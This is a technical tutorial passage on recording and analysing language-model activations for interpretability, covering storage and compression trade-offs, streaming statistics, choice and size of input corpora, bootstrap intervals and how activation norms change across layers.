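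He et al. recomputed the activations instead of storing them. Their program runs the language model until a buffer is full of activations, trains the SAE on vectors drawn from the buffer at random, and refills the buffer once half the vectors have been used. A single A100 GPU is enough for a model with 8 billion parameters. They estimate that storing the activations would have required about 2 TB of space and a disk that reads at least 500 MB per second. But they have to generate the same activations again for every new SAE size at the same site.

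The number of uses decides which method is faster. Let g be the time needed to compute all the activations once, w the time to write them to disk, and r the time to read them back. Using them k times takes kg with recomputing and g + w + kr with storing, so storing is faster when

$$k > \frac{g + w}{g - r}$$

If writing activations takes as long as computing them, and reading them takes a fifth as long, the right-hand side is 2.5, so storing saves time from the third use. If reading is slower than computing, storing never saves time. Draye and colleagues plot this break-even point for their own software. Several machines can fill the store at the same time, which makes the break-even point come sooner but doesn't reduce the total GPU time.

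In the 2.6 TB example, reading the stored activations may well take longer than recomputing them. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running 10 million tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about seven minutes. Reading 2.6 TB at 500 MB per second takes almost an hour and a half. Stored activations do stay the same, though, whereas rerunning the model with updated software may produce slightly different values.

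*MISTIQUE* (Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues, 2018) describes an older system that automatically chose between re-running a model and reading its stored activations, based on which it estimated would be quicker for each question a researcher asked. The system worked with image networks and conventional prediction models. On neural networks, it answered questions up to 210 times faster and used up to 6 times less storage.

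### Reading speed and shuffling

SAEs are so small that they train through data very quickly. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 vectors per second. At 14,336 bytes per vector, one SAE requires a read speed of 1.2 GiB per second. They therefore had several training jobs share each disk read. A server loads a slice of the data into a buffer, and all the jobs working on that site take their batches from it. Jobs that fall behind may see different data, or the same data in another order.

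In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained some SAE-like models on many layers together and note that the input batches grow in proportion to the number of layers. Stored files grow the same way when they hold the activations needed to compare all of a model's layers.

SAE training also needs the vectors in random order, because neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations and a batch of them would contain little variety. Shuffling is harder on disk than in memory. Anthropic first had several jobs each read the entire dataset and write out a share of the shuffled result, which eventually took days. In the replacement, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it across, for example, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order. They still need to be shuffled together, but that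 task is 100 times smaller. If a machine can hold 100 GB in memory, two passes are enough for 10 TB and three for 1,000 TB.

A partial shuffle may be good enough. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within buckets of about a million vectors and suspected that a perfect shuffle would not have helped much, though they didn't test this systematically.

Comparing layers rarely requires shuffling, since an average or a covariance is the same in any order. If the files are shuffled anyway, a paired comparison is valid only if every site has the same order. Even a small misalignment can greatly distort the comparison. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) shifted one copy of a recording by a single token as a check, and the correlation between the two copies' SAE features fell from 1 to between 0.15 and 0.38.

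### Fewer bits per number

Storing activations in 16 bits rather than 32 halves the file size and often loses nothing. If the model runs in bf16, its activations are already in bf16, so a bf16 file stores them exactly. If the model runs in 32-bit precision, fp16 is more accurate than bf16, but it can't represent values above 65,504.

Going below 16 bits usually means replacing each number with a small integer. The 8-bit version, int8, divides by a scale s and rounds:

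$$s = \frac{\max |x|}{127}, \qquad q = \text{round}(x/s), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,q$$

The file stores each number x as an integer q between −127 and 127, along with one scale s for each group of numbers. Reading the file back gives x̂, which differs from x by at most half of s.

This method works badly when a group's largest value is much bigger than the rest. Suppose most values are around 1 but one is 1,000, as happens with massive activations. Then s is 7.9, so the 1,000 is stored almost exactly, but every value between −3.9 and 3.9 becomes zero. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, and every value with magnitude below 71 becomes zero.

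How much this matters depends on which numbers share a scale. Draye and colleagues use a single scale for a whole layer within each chunk of data, so one extreme token can spoil the precision of every other token in the chunk. They report a 12.5% reconstruction error for int8. Yeung gave each token its own scale and measured a 2.7% error for int8 in GPT-2, dividing the length of the error by the length of the original data. If the two papers measure error the same way, the shared scale may explain much of the difference, but the papers also used different models.

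Giving each token its own scale doesn't help when the same few coordinates are large on every token. The solution is to standardise each coordinate before rounding, by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. The file needs only these two extra numbers per coordinate, which are used to reverse the standardisation when the file is read. In Yeung's GPT-2 recording, this reduced the error of 4-bit storage from 46% to 10% without making the file noticeably larger.

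Yeung also tested whether SAEs trained on compressed data would learn the same features as an SAE trained on the 32-bit original, using a recording of 20 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. A feature counted as recovered if its values had a correlation above 0.9 with those of a feature in the new SAE.

| What the SAE was trained on | Bytes per token | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | 59% |
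| 8-bit, one scale per token | 772 | 47% |
| 4-bit, standardised coordinates | 388 | 38% |
| Original data, different random seed | 3,072 | 23% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 16% |
| The 256 directions of greatest variance, in 16-bit | 512 | 8% |
| 256 random directions, in 16-bit | 512 | 3% |

SAE training is so sensitive that when Yeung changed one value in a million by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow, only 70.5% of the features reappeared. These percentages are therefore best compared with the row for a different random seed, which shows how much the features vary when the data stays the same. Standardised 4-bit storage changes the features less than a new seed does, while plain 4-bit storage and both ways of dropping directions change them more. In tests on two layers of the larger model Pythia-1.4B, plain 4-bit storage again changed the features more than a new seed,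 and standardised 4-bit storage changed them less. The standardised storage in those tests also used a random rotation, which made no detectable difference in GPT-2.

Probes are closer to how most people use recorded activations, and compression affects them less. A probe for the topic of news articles lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy with plain 4-bit storage and 1.6 points when only the 256 directions of greatest variance were kept. Its accuracy did not measurably change with standardised and rotated 4-bit storage.

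Yeung did not test similarity scores such as CKA. Plain 4-bit storage might leave CKA nearly unchanged, because the usual version depends mostly on the directions of greatest variance, which a coarse scale preserves best. CCA gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones, so it should change more. It would be easy to check either score by computing it on a small sample with and without compression.

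Storing activations much more precisely than the model computes them has little benefit. Running GPT-2 in bf16 rather than 32-bit precision changed its activations by 0.98%, whereas standardising and rotating the coordinates and storing them in 8 bits changed them by 0.55%.

General-purpose compression programs can shrink the files further without additional loss. In Yeung's tests, the program zstd made fp16 files 8% smaller and standardised 4-bit files 22% smaller. Plain 4-bit files shrank by 62%, presumably because so many of their values had become zero. Smaller files can be slower to read because decoding takes time. On one Apple computer with the files already in memory, fp16 data loaded at 445,000 tokens per second and standardised, rotated 4-bit data at 162,000. Draye and colleagues offer zstd for smaller files and a lighter program, LZ4, for faster reading.

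### Summaries computed in passing

Vartak and colleagues warned that, without stored activations, one CCA-based analysis of an image network would require running the network more than 200 times over the full dataset. This is a problem only if each run answers a single question. A program can instead update many statistics as the vectors arrive and then discard them.

For the mean and variance of one coordinate, it has to remember three numbers: the count n, the mean μ, and the sum M of squared deviations from the mean. When a new value x arrives, Welford's update (named after the statistician B. P. Welford) is

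$$n \leftarrow n+1, \qquad \delta = x - \mu, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\delta}{n}, \qquad M \leftarrow M + \delta\,(x - \mu)$$

The last step uses the new mean. The variance is M/(n − 1). With the values 4, 6 and 11, the mean goes from 4 to 5 to 7 and M from 0 to 2 to 26, so the variance is 13, the same as when it is calculated from the complete list. For the 32-layer example, storing the means and variances of all coordinates takes 1 MiB in 32-bit precision.

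Adding up the values and their squares is simpler, but it loses precision when the mean is large compared with the spread. For a coordinate with mean 1,000 and variance 1, the final step subtracts 1,000,000 from about 1,000,001, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart. The running totals also need at least 32 bits, even when the model runs in bf16. A bf16 counter that goes up by one stops at 256 because bf16 can't represent 257.

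GPUs process thousands of tokens at once, so in practice the program computes n, μ and M for each batch and merges them. For batches A and B,

$$M = M_A + M_B + (\mu_B - \mu_A)^2\,\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

The covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, has a similar update:

$$C \leftarrow C + (x - \mu_{\text{old}})(x - \mu_{\text{new}})^\top$$

Here x and μ are whole vectors. Dividing C by n − 1 at the end gives the covariance. In the example, C is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which takes 64 MiB per layer in 32-bit precision and 2 GiB for all 32 layers.

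Replacing one of the two factors in a layer's covariance with the same token's vector from another layer gives a cross-covariance between the layers. Both vectors come from the same forward pass, so they are already paired. Linear CKA (the version based on dot products) and CCA can both be computed exactly from the two layers' covariances and their cross-covariance. Computing CKA from the table of similarities between inputs would instead require 10¹⁴ entries for 10 million tokens. With 32 layers there are 496 pairs, and the covariances and cross-covariances together take 33 GiB, which fits on one large GPU beside the model. Updating them takes about as much arithmetic as running the model, so the job takes perhaps twice as long as running the model alone.

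Reservoir sampling keeps a random selection of complete vectors when nobody knows in advance how many tokens will come. The program saves the first k tokens. When token number i arrives after that, the program saves it with probability k/i and, if it does, discards one of the saved tokens at random. A saved token survives step i with probability

$$1 - \frac{k}{i} \cdot \frac{1}{k} = \frac{i-1}{i}$$

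and multiplying these probabilities up to step n leaves every token with the same chance, k/n, of being in the final sample. The program has to make this decision once per token and apply it to all layers, or the rows will no longer be paired. A sample of 100,000 tokens from all 32 layers takes 26 GB.

A random sample will miss most rare events. To address this when collecting examples of what activates each SAE feature, Anthropic ran one pass over 100 million tokens in which each job kept the tokens with the highest values for a feature, plus ten times as many random tokens that activated it. A later pass merged the lists.

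Quantile sketches estimate medians and percentiles. DDSketch, for example, counts how many values fall into each of a series of bins that are each about 2% wider than the last. Any percentile estimate is then within 1% of the true value. Covering positive and negative numbers with magnitudes from 0.0001 to 10,000 takes about 1,840 bins per coordinate, or roughly 1 GB for the whole example.

Each of these summaries allows some later comparisons and rules out others:

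| What is kept | Size in the example | Still possible | No longer possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector, in 16-bit | 2.6 TB | Any comparison | – |
| Mean and variance of each coordinate | 1 MiB | Comparing the centre and spread of each coordinate | Percentiles, relations between coordinates, paired comparisons |
| Covariance and mean of each layer | 2 GiB | Effective rank, and distances between clouds that use only mean and covariance | Percentiles, paired comparisons |
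| All covariances and cross-covariances | 33 GiB | Linear CKA and CCA for every pair of layers | Nearest neighbours, and CKA with most other similarity functions |
| Quantile sketch of each coordinate | about 1 GB | Medians, tails, and distances between distributions of single coordinates | Relations between coordinates, paired comparisons |
| 100,000 random tokens, all layers | 26 GB | Any comparison, with sampling error | Reliable study of rare tokens |

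Another option is to save a few numbers for each token, such as the length of its vector at every layer. At 16-bit precision, these lengths take 64 bytes per token, or 640 MB for the example. A researcher can still look up individual tokens or leave some out later.

Two covariance matrices are easy to merge, but the result can't be split afterwards. If a few tokens with enormous values have gone into it, removing them requires their original vectors. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both exclude the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text from their training data. For other groups that might behave differently, such as program code and ordinary prose, it is safer to keep separate summaries and merge them at the end. Saving a small random sample of full vectors as well makes it possible to check whether a surprising score comes from a few extreme tokens.

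## Which inputs to use, and how many

Recorded activations describe a model only on the texts it was given. Several teams have tested how much the texts matter by keeping a model fixed and changing the input. The choice of text affected what a single coordinate seemed to represent, how well a compressed model worked, and how similar two models looked. But results from two random samples of the same source sometimes differed about as much as results from two different sources, so a researcher needs to know how much results vary by chance before attributing a difference to the kind of text.

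### Representative of what?

No set of texts is representative in general. Pretraining text, such as web pages, covers the widest range of what a model has learned to predict. Real users' prompts are better for studying how a chatbot handles requests, and the model's own replies are better for a probe that will monitor its answers. A narrow task makes an experiment cleaner, but the results may not hold for other tasks. For example, *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) used 1,000 texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, to compare GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it. The similarity scores might be different for program code.

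Google's SAE projects changed the inputs they used for chat models. To train SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues put ordinary pretraining documents inside the model's chat template, the fixed markers that show who is speaking. Each document was formatted as a user's message, and the data contained no replies. For the Gemma 3 chat models, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had each model generate its own replies. They then trained the base model's SAEs further on these conversations.

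The new data is closer to how people use chat models, but the main text of the paper doesn't compare it with the old data. The nearest evidence is a test by Lieberum and colleagues on 1,024 replies from the Gemma 2 9B chat model. They replaced real activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. SAEs trained on the base model did almost as well as those trained on the chat model, though they failed to reconstruct a somewhat larger share of the activations' variance. The two measures may differ because some features specific to chat have little effect on the next token. Neither set of SAEs was trained on replies, so the test doesn't show what replies would have added.

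Replies also complicate comparisons between models. A paired comparison needs the same text in both models, but a base model and its chat version will write different replies. Running one model's replies through both models solves this. Those replies will usually be more predictable to the model that wrote them, so the comparison is worth repeating with the other model's replies.

### One coordinate, four sources

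In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a masked language model. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final layer's vector at the special token that BERT's tokenizer adds to the start. They then chose one coordinate of this vector, which they call a neuron, and found the ten sentences where its value was highest.

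For coordinate 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what various songs mean. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with a date and described historical events. Those from the novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who looked at only one source would have found a convincing explanation that failed on the others.

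Other coordinates behaved the same way. Pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for coordinates and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions gave similar results to coordinates, with patterns in 82% of their top-ranked sets.

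Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the vectors are arranged. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space, and a linear classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences on the same subject lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore often share a subject, even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject. They add that annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

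Some directions had a consistent meaning. The team sorted each source's sentences by their value at a coordinate, divided them into five groups, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single source, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of coordinate–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four sources, though this would almost never happen by chance.

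The experiment covered one token position in the final layer, with an informal look at two earlier layers, and didn't compare two samples from the same source. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for SAE features. In its tests, one language model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it, and another scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activations or fits the texts. The paper scored the same features on four corpora: the Pile (a varied collection used for pretraining), C4 (filtered web text), Wikipedia and code from GitHub.

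They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time and around 0 if the scores are no more consistent than chance. Across corpora it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the scoring method. Across random draws from a single corpus it was no higher, at −0.08 to 0.35, so some of the disagreement between corpora is probably sampling noise. However, the language models that write and score the explanations may add noise that raw activations don't have.

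A layer's average score can be reliable even when a list of its most unusual coordinates is not. With one scoring method, the mean score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. But with another method, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random selections would.

Studies that train a new SAE on each corpus also need to compare SAEs trained on the same corpus with different random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two large SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in random seed shared just 30% of their features. A difference between corpora has to be larger than the difference between seeds before the corpus can explain it.

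### Calibration text for compression

Model compression provides a larger set of experiments. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Many methods first run a small set of texts, the calibration set, through the model and record the inputs X to each layer. They then look for compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

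where W is the original weight matrix and each column of X is one token. An error in the weights counts only if the calibration texts produce activations that expose it, so the result depends on the choice of text.

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, applied four compression methods to nine models. They drew ten non-overlapping calibration sets from each of five text sources, and every set had 128 texts of 2,048 tokens. This produced 1,800 compressed models. They tested each one on ten tasks, such as answering science questions, and measured its perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

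Sets from the same source could lead to quite different models. When SparseGPT, a pruning method, compressed LLaMA-7B with ten different sets from C4, accuracy on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task, ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. Averaging over all ten tasks hid most of this variation, with standard deviations of about half a point. The source of the text mattered too:

| Calibration source for LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on ten tasks |
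|---|---|---|
| C4 | 11.06 | 53.9% |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 11.32 | 52.5% |
| RedPajama (mixed pretraining text) | 10.71 | 53.3% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered web text) | 10.91 | 54.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.96 | 52.0% |
| No compression | 5.68 | 64.3% |

Wikipedia gave the worst accuracy but the best perplexity, presumably because the perplexity test also consists of Wikipedia text. A layer or probe chosen on one corpus can likewise look better than it is when tested on more of that corpus.

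The effect depends heavily on the method. The best and worst sources usually differed by about 0.2 points with the quantisation method SpQR, which loses almost nothing, but by 3.6 points with SparseGPT on Vicuna-7B.

Newer studies have moved beyond pretraining corpora, although 128 texts from C4 are still the default for pruning, according to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025). In earlier work, C4 preserved coding ability fairly well at moderate levels of pruning, but *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that it fails badly when the method removes 60% of the weights. The loss is easy to miss in an average over many abilities. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) also found that the effect of the calibration text differed greatly between tasks. It was strong for sentiment classification but not for judging whether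 two sentences mean the same thing.

Several groups now calibrate with text the model wrote itself. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) compared calibration texts for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models' own reasoning worked better than the alternatives on every benchmark except AIME, a mathematics competition. Keeping only the answers eliminated the advantage over an existing set of mathematical reasoning texts. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that the apparent quality and coherence of the samples may not matter most.

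All these experiments measure the accuracy of compressed models, not the similarity of layers, but they suggest that web text exercises too little of what a model uses for code or long reasoning. If so, a similarity score computed on web text could miss differences between layers that matter for those tasks.

### What becomes a row

If every token gets its own row, long texts and common tokens dominate the activation matrix. In English, a large share of the rows will be commas and words like "the". Using every token is appropriate for studying a layer's typical activity, but not for studying how the layer represents whole texts.

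If only the last token of each text becomes a row, the row depends on which token that is. A text that ends with a full stop will produce a different vector from one cut off mid-sentence. Chat templates avoid this problem because they end every prompt with the same marker, so differences between the rows come from what precedes it.

Averaging activations over a text's tokens, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka did, removes most of what distinguishes one token from another. Suppose 5% of a coordinate's variance comes from differences between texts and 95% from differences between tokens within a text. If the tokens vary independently around their text's mean, averaging 1,024 of them divides the within-text part by about 1,024, so differences between texts make up 98% of the remaining variance. Two layers can therefore look alike after averaging because they group texts by subject in the same way,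 even if they represent individual words differently.

The first token can distort an average over a text's tokens, because in many models a few of its coordinates have enormous values. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and 1 everywhere else, its mean is about 17 in a text of 64 tokens and about 5 in a text of 256. The averages for different texts would then differ mainly by text length. Leaving the first token's activations out of the average solves this, but the token itself should stay in the input, because later tokens attend to it and their activations would change without it. If a tokenizer adds no start token, the first ordinary token often has the same huge values, so filtering by position is safer than filtering by token.

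Padding rows should always be removed. Removing end markers and template markers is optional, but they repeat in every text and can make up a large part of the data. For example, if a template adds ten tokens to a 20-token question, a third of the rows come from the template. Lieberum and colleagues left out the template tokens before the user's message because they were identical in every document and their activation vectors had much larger norms than those of other tokens.

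Templates also affect comparisons between a base model and its chat version. If each model gets its usual format, the result combines the effects of training and the template. Running both models on both formats separates these effects.

Activations also change with a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of their SAEs was close to zero at the first few tokens and then rose quickly. For attention outputs it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly, and for the residual stream it levelled off more slowly. A recording of 32-token snippets, the length van der Ben and colleagues used, therefore contains a different mix of activations from a recording of 1,024-token texts. Recordings that will be compared should use texts of the same length.

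*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) describes the usual procedure in model compression, which joins documents into one sequence with delimiters between them. Unless the software blocks attention across the delimiters, the first tokens of one document can attend to the end of an unrelated one.

### When two models split text differently

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so token 57 in one model may not cover the same characters as token 57 in another. Using one row per text avoids the problem. To keep token-level detail, a researcher can match tokens by where they end in the original text.

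Suppose model A splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", while model B splits it into "tok", "en" and "ization". A's tokens end after characters 5 and 12, and B's end after characters 3, 5 and 12. The matched rows are those at characters 5 and 12, where both decoder-only models have processed the same characters, even though B has used one more token. B's row at character 3 has no match in A, so it is left out.

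This favours the ends of words, where tokenizers agree most often. Common words will keep nearly all their rows, while names, numbers and code may lose many. Averaging the vectors for each word's tokens in both models loses fewer rows, but it mixes vectors from before and after the model has seen the complete word.

### A million tokens can count as 19,000

Tokens from the same document share a subject, a style and often an author, so a second thousand tokens from one article reveals less than a thousand from a new article. Let ρ be the average correlation between two tokens of the same document at a given coordinate. This equals the share of variance that comes from differences between documents, which was 5% in the averaging example. For n tokens in documents of m tokens each, the variance of the overall mean is

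$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

where σ² is the variance of a single token's value. Independent tokens would give σ²/n, so the recording is only as informative as a smaller number of independent tokens:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With m = 1,024 and ρ = 0.05, the denominator is 52.15, so a million tokens from 977 documents have an effective sample size of about 19,000. Recording twice as many documents would double the effective sample size, while making each document twice as long would barely change it, despite doubling the number of tokens to record.

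Spreading the same million tokens over 10,000 documents, 100 from each, would raise the effective sample size to about 168,000. Taking the first 100 tokens would leave out later positions, so it is better to run the model on the full documents and save activations at 100 random positions in each. This takes about ten times as much computing but no more storage.

The correlation has to come from the data, and it will differ between coordinates, sites and layers. Let B be the variance of the document means and W the average variance within a document. Then

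$$\rho \approx \frac{B - W/m}{B - W/m + W}$$

Subtracting W/m removes the variation among document means that would arise by chance even if all documents were alike. The statistic is an intraclass correlation, which van der Ben and colleagues also used. They wanted a high value because it meant that features kept their scores, but here a high value means that extra tokens from the same document add little information.

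Each calibration set that Williams and Aletras used contains 262,144 tokens but only 128 texts. If ρ were 0.05, each set would count as about 2,500 independent tokens, which could be one reason sets from the same source gave such different results.

### Resampling whole documents

The formula applies to means. For other statistics, such as CKA, the bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. It creates many imitation datasets by drawing documents at random from the recording, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the statistic for each. In this code, `rows_of[d]` lists the rows that belong to document d, and D is the number of documents:

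```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
scores = []
for _ in range(1000):
    pick = rng.integers(0, D, size=D)
    rows = np.concatenate([rows_of[d] for d in pick])
    scores.append(score(X[rows], Y[rows]))
low, high = np.percentile(scores, [2.5, 97.5])
```

The last line gives an approximate 95% interval. Drawing single tokens instead of documents would treat all million tokens as independent. In the example, that would make the interval for a mean about seven times too narrow, since the square root of 52 is about 7.2. Each draw has to use the same rows for both layers to keep them paired.

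The best way to find out whether layers 5 and 6 are more alike than layers 5 and 20 is to compute the difference between the two similarity scores within each draw. Both scores depend on the same documents and tend to rise and fall together, so their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

Repeated documents distort some scores. If a draw includes the same document twice, each copy's nearest neighbour is the other copy in both layers, which makes the layers look more alike than they are. Drawing half the documents without repeats avoids this. For a mean, the standard deviation across such half-samples is about equal to the standard error of the full sample, so it needs no correction. For other scores this is an approximation.

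A program can run the bootstrap without keeping every vector by dividing the documents at random into 50 groups, saving one covariance matrix per group, and resampling the groups. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the 50 matrices take about 3 GiB.

These intervals describe what would happen with more documents from the same source. A narrow interval for Wikipedia gives no information about code.

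### Separate results for each domain

A random sample of user prompts may contain too few of a rare kind to be useful. If 5% of prompts are in languages other than English, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them. Recording 1,000 prompts from each group gives usable results for every group. The overall mean is then the average of the group means, weighted by each group's share of real use, and the bootstrap resamples prompts separately within each group.

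Similarity scores don't combine this way, and a score for the pooled data can be misleading. Suppose half the rows come from code and half from prose, and the gap between the two groups accounts for half the variance in each layer. The rest of the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions and is unrelated between the layers. With many rows, linear CKA would be about 0.99, because it squares the variance along each direction, which makes the gap outweigh the other 100 directions combined. The score would be near zero for the code alone or the prose alone.

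Reporting results separately for each type of text is useful in practice too. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on parts of the Pile and found that they worked best on mathematics problems and worst on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, possibly because their training data was mostly English.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, grouped 800 reasoning problems by how many of 14 models solved them, and computed CKA between every pair of models at the last token of the input. Across all four subjects, the average was 0.897 for hard problems and 0.830 for easy ones, so the models seemed more alike on the problems they failed. On grade-school mathematics alone, the order reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, so a general claim based on the pooled averages would have been wrong for that subject.

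The hard group has 201 problems and the easy group has 224, so they are reasonably comparable. CKA was 0.912 on five problems that all 14 models solved, but CKA is biased upwards in small samples, so that figure means little.

### Finding a sufficient number

The simplest way to find out whether a sample is large enough is to plot the result against the number of documents, starting at 50, for example, and doubling repeatedly. At each size, the plot should show the average and spread of the statistic across several samples that don't overlap. The sample is large enough when the average has levelled off and the spread is small compared with the differences of interest. The horizontal axis should count documents rather than tokens, because adding tokens from the same documents can make the curve look flat too early.

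Williams and Aletras drew curves of this kind for LLaMA-7B, with ten calibration sets from C4 at each size. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the ten sets:

| Method | Perplexity with 1 text | Perplexity with 128 texts |
|---|---|---|
| SpQR (quantisation) | about 5.74 | about 5.74 |
| GPTQ (quantisation) | 6.13 ± 0.05 | 5.90 ± 0.03 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 12.50 ± 0.15 | 11.56 ± 0.06 |
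| SparseGPT (pruning) | 55.26 ± 10.82 | 11.12 ± 0.26 |

One text was nearly enough for Wanda but far too little for SparseGPT. This is probably because Wanda uses only one number for each input coordinate, its overall size, while SparseGPT inverts a matrix with an entry for every pair of coordinates. Many of these matrices in LLaMA-7B are 4,096 by 4,096, and the 2,048 tokens in a single text are too few to determine one fully. SparseGPT was still improving at 128 texts, and using 512 raised its mean accuracy by another 0.4 points.

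A few hundred documents may be enough to estimate the average length of a layer's vectors but too few for its covariance matrix or its rarest extreme values. Each statistic therefore needs its own curve of the estimate against the number of documents, preferably for several layers, because a sample large enough for one layer may be too small for another. Once the curve is flat, the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many.

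## How activation statistics change from layer to layer

Once a recording is large enough, the usual first step is to summarize each layer's activations with a single number, such as the average length of its vectors, and plot that number against depth. Researchers have drawn these curves for dozens of language models, and several shapes recur, but some of the most striking come almost entirely from the first token of each text. Unless noted otherwise, the curves below describe the residual stream after each layer.

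### Vector length

The length, or norm, of a vector h is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. When a layer adds an update u, the new length follows from

$$\lVert h+u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Suppose the stream has length 10 and the update has length 3. The result has length 13 if the two point the same way, 7 if they point in opposite directions, and 10.4 if they are at right angles. Unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles, so the stream gets longer unless the updates systematically point against it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case in which L independent updates of length 1 produce a stream of length about √L. Growth can be faster early in training, according to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026),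 because the updates then point roughly the same way as the embedding and their lengths add up.

In trained models, the length of the residual stream often grows faster than √L. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work that found exponential growth in several models. In GPT-2 XL, the average length rises by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. If the updates were at right angles to the stream, each layer would have to add a vector 30% as long as the stream to sustain this rate, so the updates must grow too. Ferrando and colleagues note that the matrices that write to the stream get larger with depth, while those that read from it stay about the same size. One possible reason for the growth is that each block receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which makes it easier to outweigh old information with larger vectors than to cancel it exactly.

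The size of the increase varies a lot, and some published figures may be unreliable. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives mean lengths for LLaMA-3.2-1B of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31, but this model has only 16 layers, so the second figure may belong to a different model. Lengths can also decrease, as they do over some layers of Gemma 7B and certain EleutherAI models.

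Because the stream gets longer, it also helps to divide the length of each layer's update by the length of the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 70B and found that the ratio dropped sharply near the middle and stayed low until the last few layers. Most of the later layers therefore change the stream less in proportion to its length, but a small change in the right direction can still alter the output.

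Within a layer, most tokens have activation vectors of similar length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated lengths in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The usual exception is the first token, whose vector can be a thousand times as long as the others.

### Mean, variance and kurtosis

The average squared length of a layer's vectors is the sum, over all coordinates, of the squared mean and the variance:

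$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2 = \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A rise in length must therefore come from larger means, larger variances or both. Plotting the two parts separately shows whether the cloud of vectors has moved away from the origin or spread out. If both parts grow in proportion, only the overall scale has changed, and the normalisation before the next block will remove most of that change.

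A single token can account for most of a coordinate's variance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA2-7B the largest coordinate of the first token averages 2,557, while the median magnitude in the layer is about 0.2. If this coordinate were near zero at the other 4,095 tokens of a text, its standard deviation would still be about 40. A reader who saw only the standard deviation might think the coordinate varied widely from token to token.

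For the coordinates of one token's vector, kurtosis (the measure of heavy tails) is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)^2\right)^2}$$

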